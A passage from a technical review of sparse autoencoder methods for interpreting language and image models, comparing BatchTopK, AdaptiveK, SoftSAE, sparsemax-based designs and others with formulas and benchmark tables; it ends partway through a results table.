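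Leaving out the first token helps in some models. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reduces the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share is still 99.7%. Lieberum and colleagues trained their SAEs without the tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text.

Delisle and Tan describe another problem, which pooling the selection across a batch doesn't solve. An SAE can represent the dominant direction with one aligned latent, or with several partly aligned latents whose other components cancel. Under TopK, both are equally good as long as there are enough slots, so different training runs find different solutions. On GPT-2, 5.5% of the 50 most important latents in a TopK SAE had a close match in another run, compared with 17.5% for BatchTopK, 11.5% for JumpReLU and 100% for ReLU with an L1 penalty. A penalty on size favours the single aligned latent because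 partly aligned latents need larger values to add up to the same result.

### Reconstruction on GPT-2 and Gemma

Bussmann and colleagues compared BatchTopK with TopK and JumpReLU on residual-stream activations from layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They trained each SAE on a billion tokens of web text, with $k$ set to 16, 32 or 64. The GPT-2 dictionaries had between 3,072 and 24,576 latents, and the Gemma dictionaries had 16,384. They measured normalised error and how much worse the language model predicted the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activation.

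BatchTopK had lower normalised error than TopK at all three values of $k$ on both models, and it generally harmed the models' predictions less. It also kept most of this advantage across dictionary sizes on GPT-2. The number of active latents varied widely between tokens, so the SAEs used the flexibility that batch selection allows.

On GPT-2, BatchTopK had lower normalised error than JumpReLU and harmed the model's predictions less at every $k$. On Gemma, its error was also lower at every $k$, but it harmed predictions less only at $k = 16$, so lower squared error evidently does not guarantee that an SAE preserves what the model uses.

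The comparison may also have been unfavourable to JumpReLU. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained their SAEs on eight times as many tokens as Bussmann and colleagues did, and JumpReLU's thresholds may need long training because only pre-activations close to a threshold affect that threshold. Matching the average L0 was also harder for JumpReLU, because Bussmann and colleagues had to approach each target by varying the penalty. They did not test whether people could interpret BatchTopK's latents, but expected them to be about as interpretable as TopK's because the designs are so similar.

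### Mutual Choice and Feature Choice

Ayonrinde (2024) independently arrived at nearly the same method in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*. Ayonrinde treats the selection of latents as a matching problem. A batch of $B$ tokens and a dictionary of $F$ latents have $BF$ possible matches, and the SAE chooses at most $M$ of them to minimise the total reconstruction error.

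Finding the exact answer is hard, because the benefit of one latent can depend on which others are active. Ayonrinde therefore assumes that larger pre-activations matter more, and calls this the Monotonic Importance Heuristic. The selection rules differ in the limits they add:

| Rule | Extra limit | Matches selected |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | At most $k$ latents per token | The $k$ largest values for each token |
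| Feature Choice | At most $m_i$ tokens for latent $i$ | The $m_i$ largest values for each latent |
| Mutual Choice | None | The $M$ largest values in the whole grid |

Mutual Choice is essentially BatchTopK with $M = Bk$. For perpendicular directions of length 1, the heuristic of keeping the largest pre-activations is exactly right, because a latent with value $c$ removes $c^2$ from the error. It can fail when directions overlap. Suppose an activation is $d_1 + 0.5\,d_3$, where $d_1$ and $d_3$ are perpendicular unit directions, and the dictionary also contains a unit direction $d_2$ that has a dot product of 0.9 with $d_1$ and is perpendicular to $d_3$. If each pre-activation is the dot product of the latent's direction with the activation, the values for $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ are 1, 0.9 and 0.5. The two largest belong to $d_1$ and $d_2$, although $d_1$ and $d_3$ would reconstruct the activation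 perfectly. Training can reduce this problem by adjusting the encoder, but the selection rule doesn't account for overlap.

Ayonrinde also objects that a small latent value may matter a great deal in some contexts. Latents may have different natural scales, and a rule that compares all values directly will then favour latents with large scales. JumpReLU partly avoids this because each latent has its own threshold.

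Feature Choice gives each latent a quota of tokens. The number of latents per token can still vary, and every latent is active somewhere in each batch, so none can die. Equal quotas worked badly. In a public SAE from OpenAI, Ayonrinde found that the frequency of latents roughly follows Zipf's law, as word frequencies do, and therefore set the quota of the $i$-th most common latent in proportion to

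$$\frac{1}{(i + \beta)^{\alpha}}$$

For GPT-2, the fit gave $\alpha \approx 1$ and $\beta \approx 6.8$, so the most common latent gets about 14 times as many tokens as the hundredth. With these quotas, the SAE preserved over 10% more of the language model's performance than with equal quotas.

Feature Choice sets a separate threshold for each latent. A common latent can use up its quota and be inactive on a token where it would reduce the error, while a rare latent is active on tokens where it barely reduces the error. For a fixed dictionary of perpendicular directions, Feature Choice therefore cannot have a lower error than Mutual Choice with the same total number of active latents. Any advantage must come from training, where the quotas ensure that every latent keeps receiving updates.

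Ayonrinde tested Mutual Choice and Feature Choice SAEs on layer 6 of GPT-2 Small. The inputs had unit length, and an average of 0.8% of the latents were active per token, or about 25 in the smallest dictionary and 197 in the largest. At the same sparsity, both methods preserved the model's performance better than ReLU or TopK SAEs did. But the comparison with TopK doesn't isolate the effect of letting the number of active latents vary per token, because Mutual Choice training also used a new auxiliary loss that also helps rarely active latents. The Feature Choice SAEs started as Mutual Choice SAEs and were then trained further. The training runs were also short, at about 15 million tokens if they lasted the planned 10,000 steps.

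### Later use and a proposed correction

BatchTopK is now common in SAE research. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the 252 SAEs that come with the SAEBench benchmark as covering seven designs, two of which use BatchTopK. One of those is Matryoshka BatchTopK, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) also uses both designs, with $k$ at 50 and 100. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) applies BatchTopK with $k = 128$ both to single tokens and to activations averaged over a whole turn of a conversation. With averaged inputs, the pooled budget is shared between turns, and the number of active latents no longer describes any one token.

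Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, argue that selecting activations by size creates an "activation lottery", where rare latents with very large values are selected over more informative ones with smaller values. Their Sampled-SAE first scores each latent over the whole batch and keeps only the $k\ell$ highest-scoring latents as candidates. BatchTopK then selects values from this pool. With $\ell = 1$, all tokens in the batch share $k$ latents. When the pool includes every latent, the method is the same as BatchTopK.

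Oozeer and colleagues trained these SAEs on layer 6 of Pythia-160M, using 25 million tokens. BatchTopK had the best reconstruction, but with $\ell$ between 3 and 5, some versions of Sampled-SAE predicted known concepts better from a few latents and had less feature absorption. On artificial data designed to reproduce the lottery, BatchTopK explained about 99% of the variance. Sampled-SAE did much worse, which they attribute to unstable training.

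Oozeer and colleagues' L2 score is the square root of a latent's summed squared values. It favours a latent with value 100 on 5% of tokens over one with value 10 on half of them, because their mean squared values are 500 and 50. Oozeer and colleagues say the opposite. Their "L2" and "squared L2" scores also rank latents in the same order, so any difference between the two versions must come from chance or other training details. Restricting the pool may still help, but probably because tokens have to share latents, not because the scores filter out rare large values.

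## Predicting the number of latents from each activation

BatchTopK and JumpReLU set a cut-off, and the number of active latents is the number of values above it. An SAE can instead predict $k$ for each activation and keep the $k$ largest latent values, whereas TopK uses the same $k$ for every activation. The prediction can use the whole activation, not just the size of each latent value.

Two designs predict the number of latents from each activation. AdaptiveK predicts how complex a language model would judge the text to be, and converts that prediction into a number of latents. SoftSAE learns the number from the reconstruction error. There is no good evidence yet that either reconstructs activations better than BatchTopK, and neither paper compared the predicted numbers with measured local dimension.

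### AdaptiveK: from a rating to a number

Yao and Du (2025) proposed the method in *AdaptiveK Sparse Autoencoders*, and the version published in 2026, *AdaptiveK*, keeps its formula and main settings. The data are 260,000 passages of text and code, each 1,024 tokens long. GPT-4.1-mini rated every passage from 0 to 10. Its instructions weighted the density of concepts at 25%, vocabulary and syntax at 20% each, specialised knowledge at 15%, and logical structure and reliance on outside context at 10% each. For example, a passage of supersymmetry theory got 9.1, and a data file listing French job titles got 1.2.

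A linear probe then learned to predict the rating from the activation at the passage's last token. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant. On Pythia-70M, the predictions had a correlation of 0.72 with the ratings, so they accounted for about half the variance. A small neural network did slightly better (0.74), and a model built from decision trees did slightly worse (0.71). The probe was more accurate on larger language models.

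The last step converts the predicted rating $c$ into a number of latents:

$$k = k_{\min} + \frac{k_{\max} - k_{\min}}{1 + e^{-s(c/10 - 0.5)}}$$

With $k_{\min} = 20$, $k_{\max} = 320$ and a steepness $s$ of 6, a rating of 0 gives 34 latents, a rating of 5 gives 170 and a rating of 10 gives 306. The French job titles had a predicted rating of 3.18, which gives 95 latents. These numbers are upper limits, as in other TopK SAEs that apply ReLU. The supersymmetry passage had a limit of 298 latents but activated 242.

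Training has three phases. The first fits the probe. The second freezes the probe and trains the SAE on the squared error, a light L1 penalty and a term that revives inactive latents. The third, which takes up the last tenth of training, trains both together, with a penalty for moving the probe far from its original weights. This penalty is meant to stop the reconstruction error from corrupting the probe. As the formula is written, however, the reconstruction error can't influence the probe. The probe affects the reconstruction only through a hard top-$k$, which provides no gradient because its output doesn't change when $k$ changes by a tiny amount. The number of latents therefore depends on GPT-4.1-mini's complexity judgments, not on how many latents the SAE needs.

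### How much AdaptiveK gains from adapting

*AdaptiveK* compares the method with seven others: TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka BatchTopK, two versions of ReLU with an L1 penalty, and two designs meant to reduce shrinkage, Gated and P-anneal. Gated separates deciding whether to activate a latent from calculating its value. P-anneal gradually turns the L1 penalty into something closer to a count of active latents. All the SAEs had 16,384 latents and trained on the same 250,000 last-token activations. In eight language models with up to 14 billion parameters, AdaptiveK had a lower error than the other methods at a similar average L0.

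This training run was very short, since 250,000 activations in batches of 2,048 provide only 122 steps. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained each SAE in *SAEBench* on 500 million tokens. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, AdaptiveK explained 74% of the variance with an average limit of 214 latents, while a TopK SAE of the same size in the SoftSAE experiments explained 90% with 160. The two papers used different texts and token positions, which also affects these figures. But the gap suggests that training ended for AdaptiveK and the SAEs it was compared with well before they had finished learning, when a difference in learning rate could matter more than the rule for choosing latents.

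AdaptiveK's own settings offer a more direct test of adaptation. A low steepness gives every text nearly the same number of latents, while a high one spreads the numbers out. On Gemma 2 2B, the results were:

| Steepness $s$ | Smallest $k$ | Largest $k$ | Average $k$ | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 143 | 225 | 188 | 73.8% |
| 4 | 118 | 267 | 203 | 74.1% |
| 6 | 96 | 291 | 214 | 74.3% |
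| 8 | 80 | 304 | 222 | 74.3% |
| 12 | 58 | 315 | 232 | 74.2% |

Between the first row and the last, the range of $k$ triples and the average $k$ rises by 44, but the variance explained increases by only 0.4 percentage points. In another test, raising $k_{\max}$ from 320 to 480 added 99 latents on average and gained 2.5 points. At that rate, 44 more latents should have gained about 1 point by themselves. Moving latents from texts with low ratings to texts with high ratings therefore seems not to have helped, and may have done slight harm. The differences are small enough that chance could have affected them, but a large benefit from adaptation should have been visible.

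Training AdaptiveK on Gemma 2 2B took about 185 hours, compared with about 230 hours for each of the other methods. This is surprising, because AdaptiveK does nearly everything a TopK SAE does and also fits a probe. The saving may come from the way the code handles data. The 185 hours don't appear to include the ratings, which the paper treats as a separate step.

The AdaptiveK paper argues that the real saving is larger, because one AdaptiveK run replaces six TopK runs with different values of $k$. But AdaptiveK still requires choosing $k_{\max}$, which strongly affects the average number of active latents. Doubling $k_{\max}$ from 320 to 640 raised the average from 214 to 415.

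### Texts, not tokens

Training only on last tokens makes AdaptiveK adapt to whole texts more than to individual tokens. An appendix to *AdaptiveK* tests other positions on Gemma 2 9B. The SAE explained between 79% and 83% of the variance at all six positions, so it works on tokens in the middle of a passage. But the number of latents hardly changed: it was 267 at position 10, 285 at position 200 and 290 at position 1,000. We would expect this from a probe that learned to predict a property of the whole passage. The appendix doesn't compare different kinds of token in the same sentence, such as a comma and a rare name, for which a token-level rule would need to give different numbers of latents.

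The paper also presents the link between complexity and $k$ as a finding. On Gemma 2 2B, texts rated below 2 got 112 latents on average, and texts rated above 8 got 275. But the formula makes $k$ rise with the predicted rating, so this pattern has to appear whenever the probe works. The paper reports that the relationship is closer to linear in larger models, but this is probably just because the probe is more accurate on them. Discovering such a link would have required measuring how many latents each text needs for a given error, without using the rating.

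### SoftSAE: learning the number from the error

*SoftSAE* needs no ratings. A small network with one hidden layer reads the activation $x$ and predicts a number:

$$\hat{k}(x) = k_{\max} \cdot \text{sigmoid}(\text{MLP}(x))$$

The sigmoid function converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The hidden layer has one unit for every latent in the SAE and starts with the encoder's weights, so it has access to the same signals the encoder uses from the start.

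In all the reported experiments, $k_{\max}$ was twice the target average number of latents, so no activation could get more than that. This limit, which BatchTopK doesn't have, might be too low for data whose dimension varies widely. For example, the five clusters of Hindupur and colleagues have an average dimension of about 48, which would put the limit at about 95, but the largest cluster has 126 dimensions.

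The training loss adds a budget term to the squared error. If $\bar{k}$ is the average prediction and $k$ is the target, the term is a softplus function:

$$S = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln\left(1 + e^{\beta(\bar{k} - k)}\right)$$

This is a rounded version of a penalty that is zero below the target and rises by 1 for every latent above it. With $\beta = 5$, its slope is 0.01 one latent below the target, 0.5 at the target and 0.99 one latent above it. SoftSAE rounds the corner because training settles near the target, where an abrupt change of slope makes training unstable. SoftSAE also reports that without the small penalty just below the target, models tended to use too many latents after training.

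Because the budget applies only to the average, an additional latent uses the same amount of it on every token. If we ignore the upper limit, the best solution therefore adds latents to each token until the last one reduces the squared error by the same amount on every token. BatchTopK's common threshold has the same effect when the directions are perpendicular. SoftSAE is therefore trained towards much the same allocation as BatchTopK, but has to learn to predict it. Like BatchTopK, it tends to favour longer activations and to miss variation spread thinly over many dimensions.

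The SoftSAE paper argues that a prediction can do better than a threshold because several large values may come from redundant latents. A network could in principle learn to lower its prediction when latents are redundant. But SoftSAE still keeps the largest values, so in the earlier example with two overlapping latents, it would select the wrong pair even if it correctly predicted two.

### A top-k that passes gradients

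With an ordinary top-$k$, the prediction network would have nothing to learn from. Predictions of 40.1 and 40.3 both round to 40, so the error is the same for both. During most of its training, SoftSAE therefore uses a soft version developed by Struski, Bednarczyk and colleagues (2025), in *LapSum*. It multiplies each latent value by a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to $\hat{k}$, which doesn't have to be a whole number. Antczak, Książek and colleagues (2026), in *Fast LapSum*, write the weight of a latent with value $r_i$ as

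$$p_i = F\left(\frac{r_i - b}{t}\right), \qquad F(u) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}e^{u} & u \le 0 \\ 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-u} & u > 0 \end{cases}$$

The method solves for the threshold $b$ that makes the weights sum to $\hat{k}$, and the temperature $t$ controls how gradual the selection is. Suppose three latents have values 2, 1 and 0, and $\hat{k} = 1.5$. At a temperature of 1, the threshold is 1 and the weights are 0.82, 0.50 and 0.18. At a temperature of 0.1, the middle weight is still 0.50, but the other two are within 0.0001 of 1 and 0. When $\hat{k}$ is a whole number, the result approaches an ordinary top-$k$ as the temperature approaches zero.

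A small increase in $\hat{k}$ now raises all the weights, and those near the threshold rise most. In the example with a temperature of 1, an increase of 0.1 adds about 0.058 to the middle weight and 0.021 to each of the others. The error therefore changes smoothly with $\hat{k}$, so its gradient during training indicates whether a token would benefit from more latents. For a perpendicular latent with correct value $z$ and a weight of 0.5, the squared error falls at a rate of $z^2$ per unit of weight, which equals the total reduction if the latent went from inactive to fully active.

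However, the soft weights never reach zero. A thousand latents with weights of 0.001 use only one unit of the budget, but the decoder still receives a little information from each. If nothing fixes the lengths of the latents' directions, the decoder can amplify these small contributions by making the directions longer. The SoftSAE paper describes this as the model hiding information in tiny weights. An SAE that did this would look sparse during training, then lose the hidden information when an ordinary top-$k$ replaced the soft weights.

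To prevent this, they freeze the prediction network late in training, round its predictions and switch to an ordinary top-$k$. This phase covers the last 10,000 of about 146,000 steps on Gemma 2 2B and the last 6,000 of 40,000 on CLIP, the image and caption model. The encoder and decoder can then adjust to exact selection, but the predicted numbers of latents still come from the earlier phase, when the SAE may have been using hidden information. Antczak and colleagues describe an alternative that uses an ordinary top-$k$ to compute the output and the soft version only to compute gradients, which would leave no tiny weights to exploit at any stage.

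SoftSAE takes longer to train than the methods it is compared with, at about 6 hours instead of 2.5 on Gemma 2 2B and 2 hours instead of 1.5 on CLIP. Its designers attribute this mainly to the soft top-$k$, which they expect to become a bottleneck in dictionaries of around 65,000 latents. Struski and colleagues designed the soft top-$k$ to take about as long as sorting the values. Antczak and colleagues have since found a faster method that sorts only the values near the threshold. For a list of 100 million values, it takes about 7 milliseconds instead of 5.2 seconds. They didn't test it on SAEs, which need many short lists instead of one long one, but improved code also processed sixteen lists of 4,096 values about 70 times faster.

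### Reconstruction on CLIP

*SoftSAE* reports the following results for CLIP embeddings, using dictionaries of 4,096 latents. Each cell gives the actual average L0 and the share of variance explained.

| Target $k$ | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | SoftSAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60.0, 86.3% | 61.9, 86.7% | 66.4, 85.0% | 62.6, 86.5% |
| 100 | 100.0, 90.4% | 108.3, 91.2% | 112.3, 89.6% | 104.2, 90.6% |
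| 140 | 140.0, 93.3% | 152.8, 94.3% | 155.4, 92.6% | 149.3, 93.5% |
| 180 | 180.0, 95.5% | 195.7, 96.3% | 198.5, 94.7% | 187.2, 95.4% |
| 220 | 220.0, 97.0% | 235.2, 97.7% | 238.8, 96.0% | 223.5, 96.8% |
| 260 | 260.0, 98.0% | 274.3, 98.5% | 278.7, 96.8% | 268.3, 97.8% |

The three methods with a variable number of latents all used more latents than the target. This may be because they were trained on CC3M images and tested on a different collection, ImageNet. Comparing rows directly therefore puts TopK at a disadvantage, because it used fewer latents.

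Interpolating between TopK's results allows a rough comparison at the same average L0. BatchTopK explains about 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points more variance than TopK, while SoftSAE explains between 0 and 0.4 points less. The paper's main text reports a small advantage for TopK over both, which doesn't match this table for BatchTopK. Either way, predicting the number of latents did not improve reconstruction here.

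### Splitting and absorption

A low error doesn't guarantee useful latents, so the SoftSAE paper also reports several tests from *SAEBench*. Two of them concern faults that *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studied using the first letters of tokens, which are easy to check.

In feature splitting, several latents each cover part of one concept. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". To count splits, they train a classifier for each letter on the most useful latent, then on the best two, and so on. An additional latent counts as a split if it raises the classifier's F1 score by more than 0.03. An average of 1 means one main latent per letter.

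In feature absorption, a more specific latent takes over the role of a general one on some inputs, as in the earlier example of "fruit" and "apple". In another SAE, a latent was active on most tokens that start with "s" but not on "short". A latent for the word "short" was active instead, and its direction pointed partly towards "starts with S". Chanin and colleagues showed that the language model relied on this part of the direction to name the first letter. Removing the "short" latent strongly affected the model's ability to do this, but had little effect once they had taken out that part.

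Absorption saves a latent without making the reconstruction worse, so the active count can fall while the local dimension stays the same.

Karvonen and colleagues defined an absorption score that also covers partial absorption. A probe finds the direction in the model's activations that best predicts a letter. Let $M$ be the amount of this direction that the letter's main latents contribute to the reconstruction, and $A$ the amount that other latents contribute. The score for a token is $A/(A + M)$ if the main latents fall short of the full amount, and zero otherwise. For example, if the main latents contribute a quarter of the total, the score is 0.75. The final score is the average over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly. With the published settings, any other active latent that points even slightly in the probe's direction adds to $A$, so ordinary overlap between directions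 probably explains part of the score.

### The comparison on Gemma 2 2B

The table below gives SoftSAE's results for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 latents. The last two columns show whether a few latents capture a concept cleanly, and higher values are better. In spurious correlation removal (SCR), a classifier learns from biased data, such as biographies in which the professors are men and the nurses are women. Researchers then switch off the two latents most closely linked to gender, and the score is the share of the accuracy lost to the bias that this recovers. In targeted probe perturbation (TPP), researchers switch off the ten latents most closely linked to one class and measure how much more this harms that class's classifier than the others.

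| Target $k$ | Method | Average L0 | Variance explained | Absorption | Splitting | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | TopK | 20.0 | 82.8% | 0.255 | 3.038 | 0.100 | 0.014 |
| 20 | BatchTopK | 19.5 | 83.1% | 0.317 | 2.885 | 0.103 | 0.013 |
| 20 | Matryoshka | 19.5 | 81.8% | 0.105 | 1.115 | 0.178 | 0.022 |
| 20 | SoftSAE | 18.0 | 82.1% | 0.299 | 2.385 | 0.107 | 0.015 |
| 40 | TopK | 40.0 | 85.7% | 0.275 | 2.154 | 0.108 | 0.022 |
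| 40 | BatchTopK | 38.3 | 85.7% | 0.267 | 1.808 | 0.109 | 0.023 |
| 40 | Matryoshka | 37.2 | 84.5% | 0.056 | 1.038 | 0.195 | 0.044 |
| 40 | SoftSAE | 36.7 | 84.6% | 0.226 | 1.346 | 0.139 | 0.023 |
| 80 | TopK | 80.0 | 88.2% | 0.159 | 1.231 | 0.101 | 0.026 |
| 80 | BatchTopK | 75.6 | 88.2% | 0.116 | 1.038 | 0.111 | 0.023 |
| 80 | Matryoshka | 75.0 | 86.9% | 0.015 | 1.154 | 0.203 | 0.065 |
| 80 | SoftSAE | 74.4 | 87.4% | 0.093 | 1.000 | 0.100 | 0.017 |
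| 160 | TopK | 160.0 | 90.4% | 0.060 | 1.000 | 0.114 | 0.065 |
| 160 | BatchTopK | 150.6 | 90.4% | 0.064 | 1.038 | 0.098 | 0.044 |
| 160 | Matryoshka | 149.3 | 89.2% | 0.004 | 1.308 | 0.210 | 0.095 |
| 160 | SoftSAE | 152.7 | 89.1% | 0.038 | 1.115 | 0.130 | 0.060 |
| 320 | TopK | 320.0 | 92.7% | 0.048 | 1.115 | 0.131 | 0.174 |
| 320 | BatchTopK | 302.3 | 92.8% | 0.072 | 1.308 | 0.145 | 0.062 |
| 320 | Matryoshka | 297.3 | 91.4% | 0.110 | 1.231 | 0.210 | 0.178 |
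| 320 | SoftSAE | 302.4 | 92.0% | 0.029 | 1.308 | 0.178 | 0.250 |

SoftSAE used fewer latents than its target at every level. The softplus term is probably not the main reason, because BatchTopK and Matryoshka fell short by similar amounts in most cases. The test text may have activated fewer latents than the training text.

SoftSAE explained less of the variance than TopK at every level. Its lower average L0 accounts for part of the gap, but after a rough correction SoftSAE is still between 0.3 and 1.1 points behind. A perfect predictor should do at least as well as a fixed number of latents, since it could always predict that number. The remaining gap must therefore come from imperfect predictions or from the soft training.

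The results for absorption are better. SoftSAE had more absorption than TopK at a target of 20 but less at every higher target, even though it used fewer latents, which usually increases absorption. At a target of 40, it needed 35 main latents for the 26 letters, fewer than TopK's 56 but more than Matryoshka's 27.

SoftSAE's absorption score was between 3 and 10 times as high as Matryoshka's up to a target of 160, so the paper is too generous in describing their absorption results, as well as their TPP results, as comparable. SoftSAE had the lowest absorption only at 320, where it also had the best TPP score. In a larger comparison, Karvonen and colleagues likewise found that Matryoshka had less absorption than other designs at common sparsity levels but reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK and BatchTopK.

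It is unclear whether SoftSAE's advantage over TopK comes from varying the number of latents, because the two methods also differ in the soft selection and in the gradual lowering of the temperature and the target early in training. Training SoftSAE with a constant $\hat{k}$ would separate these effects. The paper's ablation removes only the gradual lowering, and this slightly worsened reconstruction on CLIP.

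### Do the predictions follow local dimension?

Both papers justify a variable number of latents by the varying complexity of the data, and *SoftSAE* explicitly refers to local dimension. It lists a theoretical link between local dimension and the number of latents as one of its contributions, and cites LIDL, a method for estimating local dimension that two of SoftSAE's four designers helped develop. But it doesn't derive the link or report any measurements of local dimension. *AdaptiveK* doesn't measure local dimension either, and checks its predictions only against the same kind of ratings its probe was trained on.

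Among photographs, SoftSAE predicted the fewest latents for single objects on plain backgrounds, many of them birds, and the most for images with several objects or with writing in them. Its designers also simplified some complex images. Covering parts of an image with black rectangles lowered the prediction, but blurring, cropping or filling in the background lowered it more. The designers suggest that the network treats the sharp edges of the rectangles as information. This experiment shows that the prediction responds to an image's content, but not that the simplified images have lower local dimension or need fewer latents.

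For text, there is some reason to expect that the predicted number of latents won't match local dimension. SoftSAE predicted more latents for sentences that take more background knowledge to understand, and AdaptiveK's ratings are higher for text with technical vocabulary and specialised knowledge. Domenichelli and colleagues found that technical prose had low local dimension and informal text had high local dimension. Like AdaptiveK, they used activations at the last token, but they studied different models and much shorter texts, so the two results might not conflict on the same data. A technical passage could also need many latents despite its low dimension if it contains many features whose strengths barely vary. The predicted numbers could then still be useful for reconstruction, but they would not track local dimension.

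## Choosing latents by competition or one at a time

AdaptiveK and SoftSAE predict how many latents to use and then select that many. Some other encoders determine the number while computing the latent values. Sparsemax divides a fixed total among the latents, and many are active when many have similar scores. Matching pursuit adds one latent at a time and can stop once the remaining error is small enough. This stopping rule ties the number of latents to local dimension more closely than the other rules do, but it has hardly been tried on real activations.

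### Sparsemax

Sparsemax, which Martins and Astudillo introduced in 2016, turns a list of scores into weights that are never negative and always sum to 1. Of all such lists of weights, it returns the one closest to the scores:

$$\text{sparsemax}(s) = \arg\min_{p}\ \|p - s\|^2 \quad \text{with } p_i \ge 0,\ \ p_1 + \dots + p_M = 1$$

The more familiar softmax function also produces weights that sum to 1, but it gives every entry a positive weight. Sparsemax sets low-scoring entries to exactly zero. The calculation has four steps:

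1. Sort the scores from highest to lowest, $s_{(1)} \ge s_{(2)} \ge \dots$
2. Find the largest $r$ for which $s_{(r)} + \frac{1}{r}\big(1 - s_{(1)} - \dots - s_{(r)}\big) > 0$. This is the number of active entries.
3. Compute the threshold $\tau = \frac{1}{r}\big(s_{(1)} + \dots + s_{(r)} - 1\big)$.
4. Subtract $\tau$ from every score and replace negative results with zero.

For the scores (2.0, 0.5, 0.2), the expression in step 2 is 1.0 for $r = 1$, −0.25 for $r = 2$ and −0.37 for $r = 3$, so only one entry is active. The threshold is 1.0 and the weights are (1, 0, 0). For the scores (0.6, 0.5, 0.4), its values are 1.0, 0.45 and 0.23, so all three entries are active. The threshold is 0.167 and the weights are (0.43, 0.33, 0.23).

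Rearranging step 2 gives a simpler test. An entry is active if the amounts by which higher scores exceed it add up to less than 1. In the first list, 2.0 exceeds 0.5 by 1.5, so 0.5 is inactive. In the second, the higher scores exceed 0.4 by 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 0.3, so 0.4 is active. Adding the same number to every score leaves these gaps, and therefore the active entries, unchanged. Multiplying every score by a number greater than 1 widens the gaps and can reduce the number of active entries. Five times the second list is (3.0, 2.5, 2.0), which has two active entries, and ten times the list has one.

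### SpaDE and distances to prototypes

SpaDE, the design by Hindupur and colleagues that came close to matching the dimension of each of their five clusters, applies sparsemax to distances. Each latent $i$ has a prototype $w_i$, a point in the space of activations, and scores higher the closer the activation is to it:

$$f(x) = \text{sparsemax}\big(-\lambda\|x - w_1\|^2,\ \dots,\ -\lambda\|x - w_M\|^2\big)$$

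In this formula, $\lambda$ is a scaling parameter, not a penalty. By the test above, a latent is active if its squared distance exceeds those of closer prototypes by a total of less than $1/\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ therefore means fewer active latents.

Suppose the prototypes lie on a line at −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the decoder uses the same four points. An activation at 0.3 then gives:

| $\lambda$ | Active latents | Weights on −1, 0 and 1 | Reconstruction |
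|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 0, 0.7, 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 |

SpaDE learns $\lambda$ during training, starting from 1 divided by twice the number of entries in the activation. The training loss includes a penalty, $\sum_i f_i \|x - w_i\|^2$, which pulls active prototypes towards the data. An ordinary L1 penalty would have no effect because the latent values always sum to 1, and SpaDE has no shrinkage for the same reason.

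Under sparsemax, SpaDE's distance-based scores are equivalent to ordinary pre-activations with a particular bias. The squared distance $\|x - w_i\|^2$ expands to $\|x\|^2 - 2 w_i \cdot x + \|w_i\|^2$, and the first term is the same for every latent, so it doesn't affect sparsemax's output. SpaDE's more flexible receptive fields come from the competition between latents, because whether one is active depends on which others are close.

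SpaDE assumes that concepts are separated by distance. This suited the six clusters in a plane. Its best latents had an F1 score of 1 for both the far clusters and the near ones that ReLU and JumpReLU could not isolate. However, it divided one cluster into two groups, and Hindupur and colleagues warn that too much sparsity can produce latents for special cases.

SpaDE's active count should rise with dimension for two reasons. First, the reconstruction is a weighted average of decoder vectors, and weighted averages of $s$ points fill at most $s - 1$ dimensions, so a flat region of dimension $m$ needs $m + 1$ active latents for perfect reconstruction. Second, distances become more alike in high dimensions. If prototypes are scattered like the data, their squared distances from a typical point vary about 4.6 times less in a 126-dimensional cluster than in a 6-dimensional one with the same total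 variance. More prototypes then have distances close enough to the smallest to be active at a given $\lambda$.

The second effect also depends on scale. Shrinking a cluster and its prototypes to half their size divides every squared distance by four, which is equivalent to dividing $\lambda$ by four. A tight cluster can therefore get more latents than a loose one of the same dimension. The five clusters had equal total variance, so this problem could not show up in the experiment.

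### The Sparsemax SAE

In April 2026, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, combined sparsemax with attention, the mechanism that language models use to move information between tokens. Attention compares a query vector with a set of key vectors and returns a weighted average of matching value vectors. In the Sparsemax SAE, the query comes from the activation, and each latent's key and value both come from one learned concept vector $c_i$:

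$$s_i = \frac{(x^\top W_Q)\cdot(c_i^\top W_K)}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i \text{sparsemax}(s)_i\; c_i^\top W_V$$

The three matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned, and $n$ is the number of entries in the activation. After training, the scores are those of a linear encoder without a bias. Doubling an activation's norm therefore doubles the gaps between scores, so the number of active latents can fall but never rise. But JumpReLU and BatchTopK usually activate more latents when the norm is larger.

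Wang and colleagues trained on activations from GPT-2 Small (layer 8, a billion tokens) and from the image encoder of CLIP (49,152 latents). They compared the design with ReLU, JumpReLU, Gated, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, with $k = 32$ for the last two, but not with SpaDE. On GPT-2 activations from web text, the normalised errors were:

| Latents in the dictionary | ReLU | JumpReLU | Gated | TopK | BatchTopK | Sparsemax |
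|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.064 | 0.051 | 0.078 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| 6,144 | 0.064 | 0.050 | 0.092 | 0.059 | 0.061 | 0.038 |
| 12,288 | 0.064 | 0.050 | 0.129 | 0.010 | 0.060 | 0.004 |
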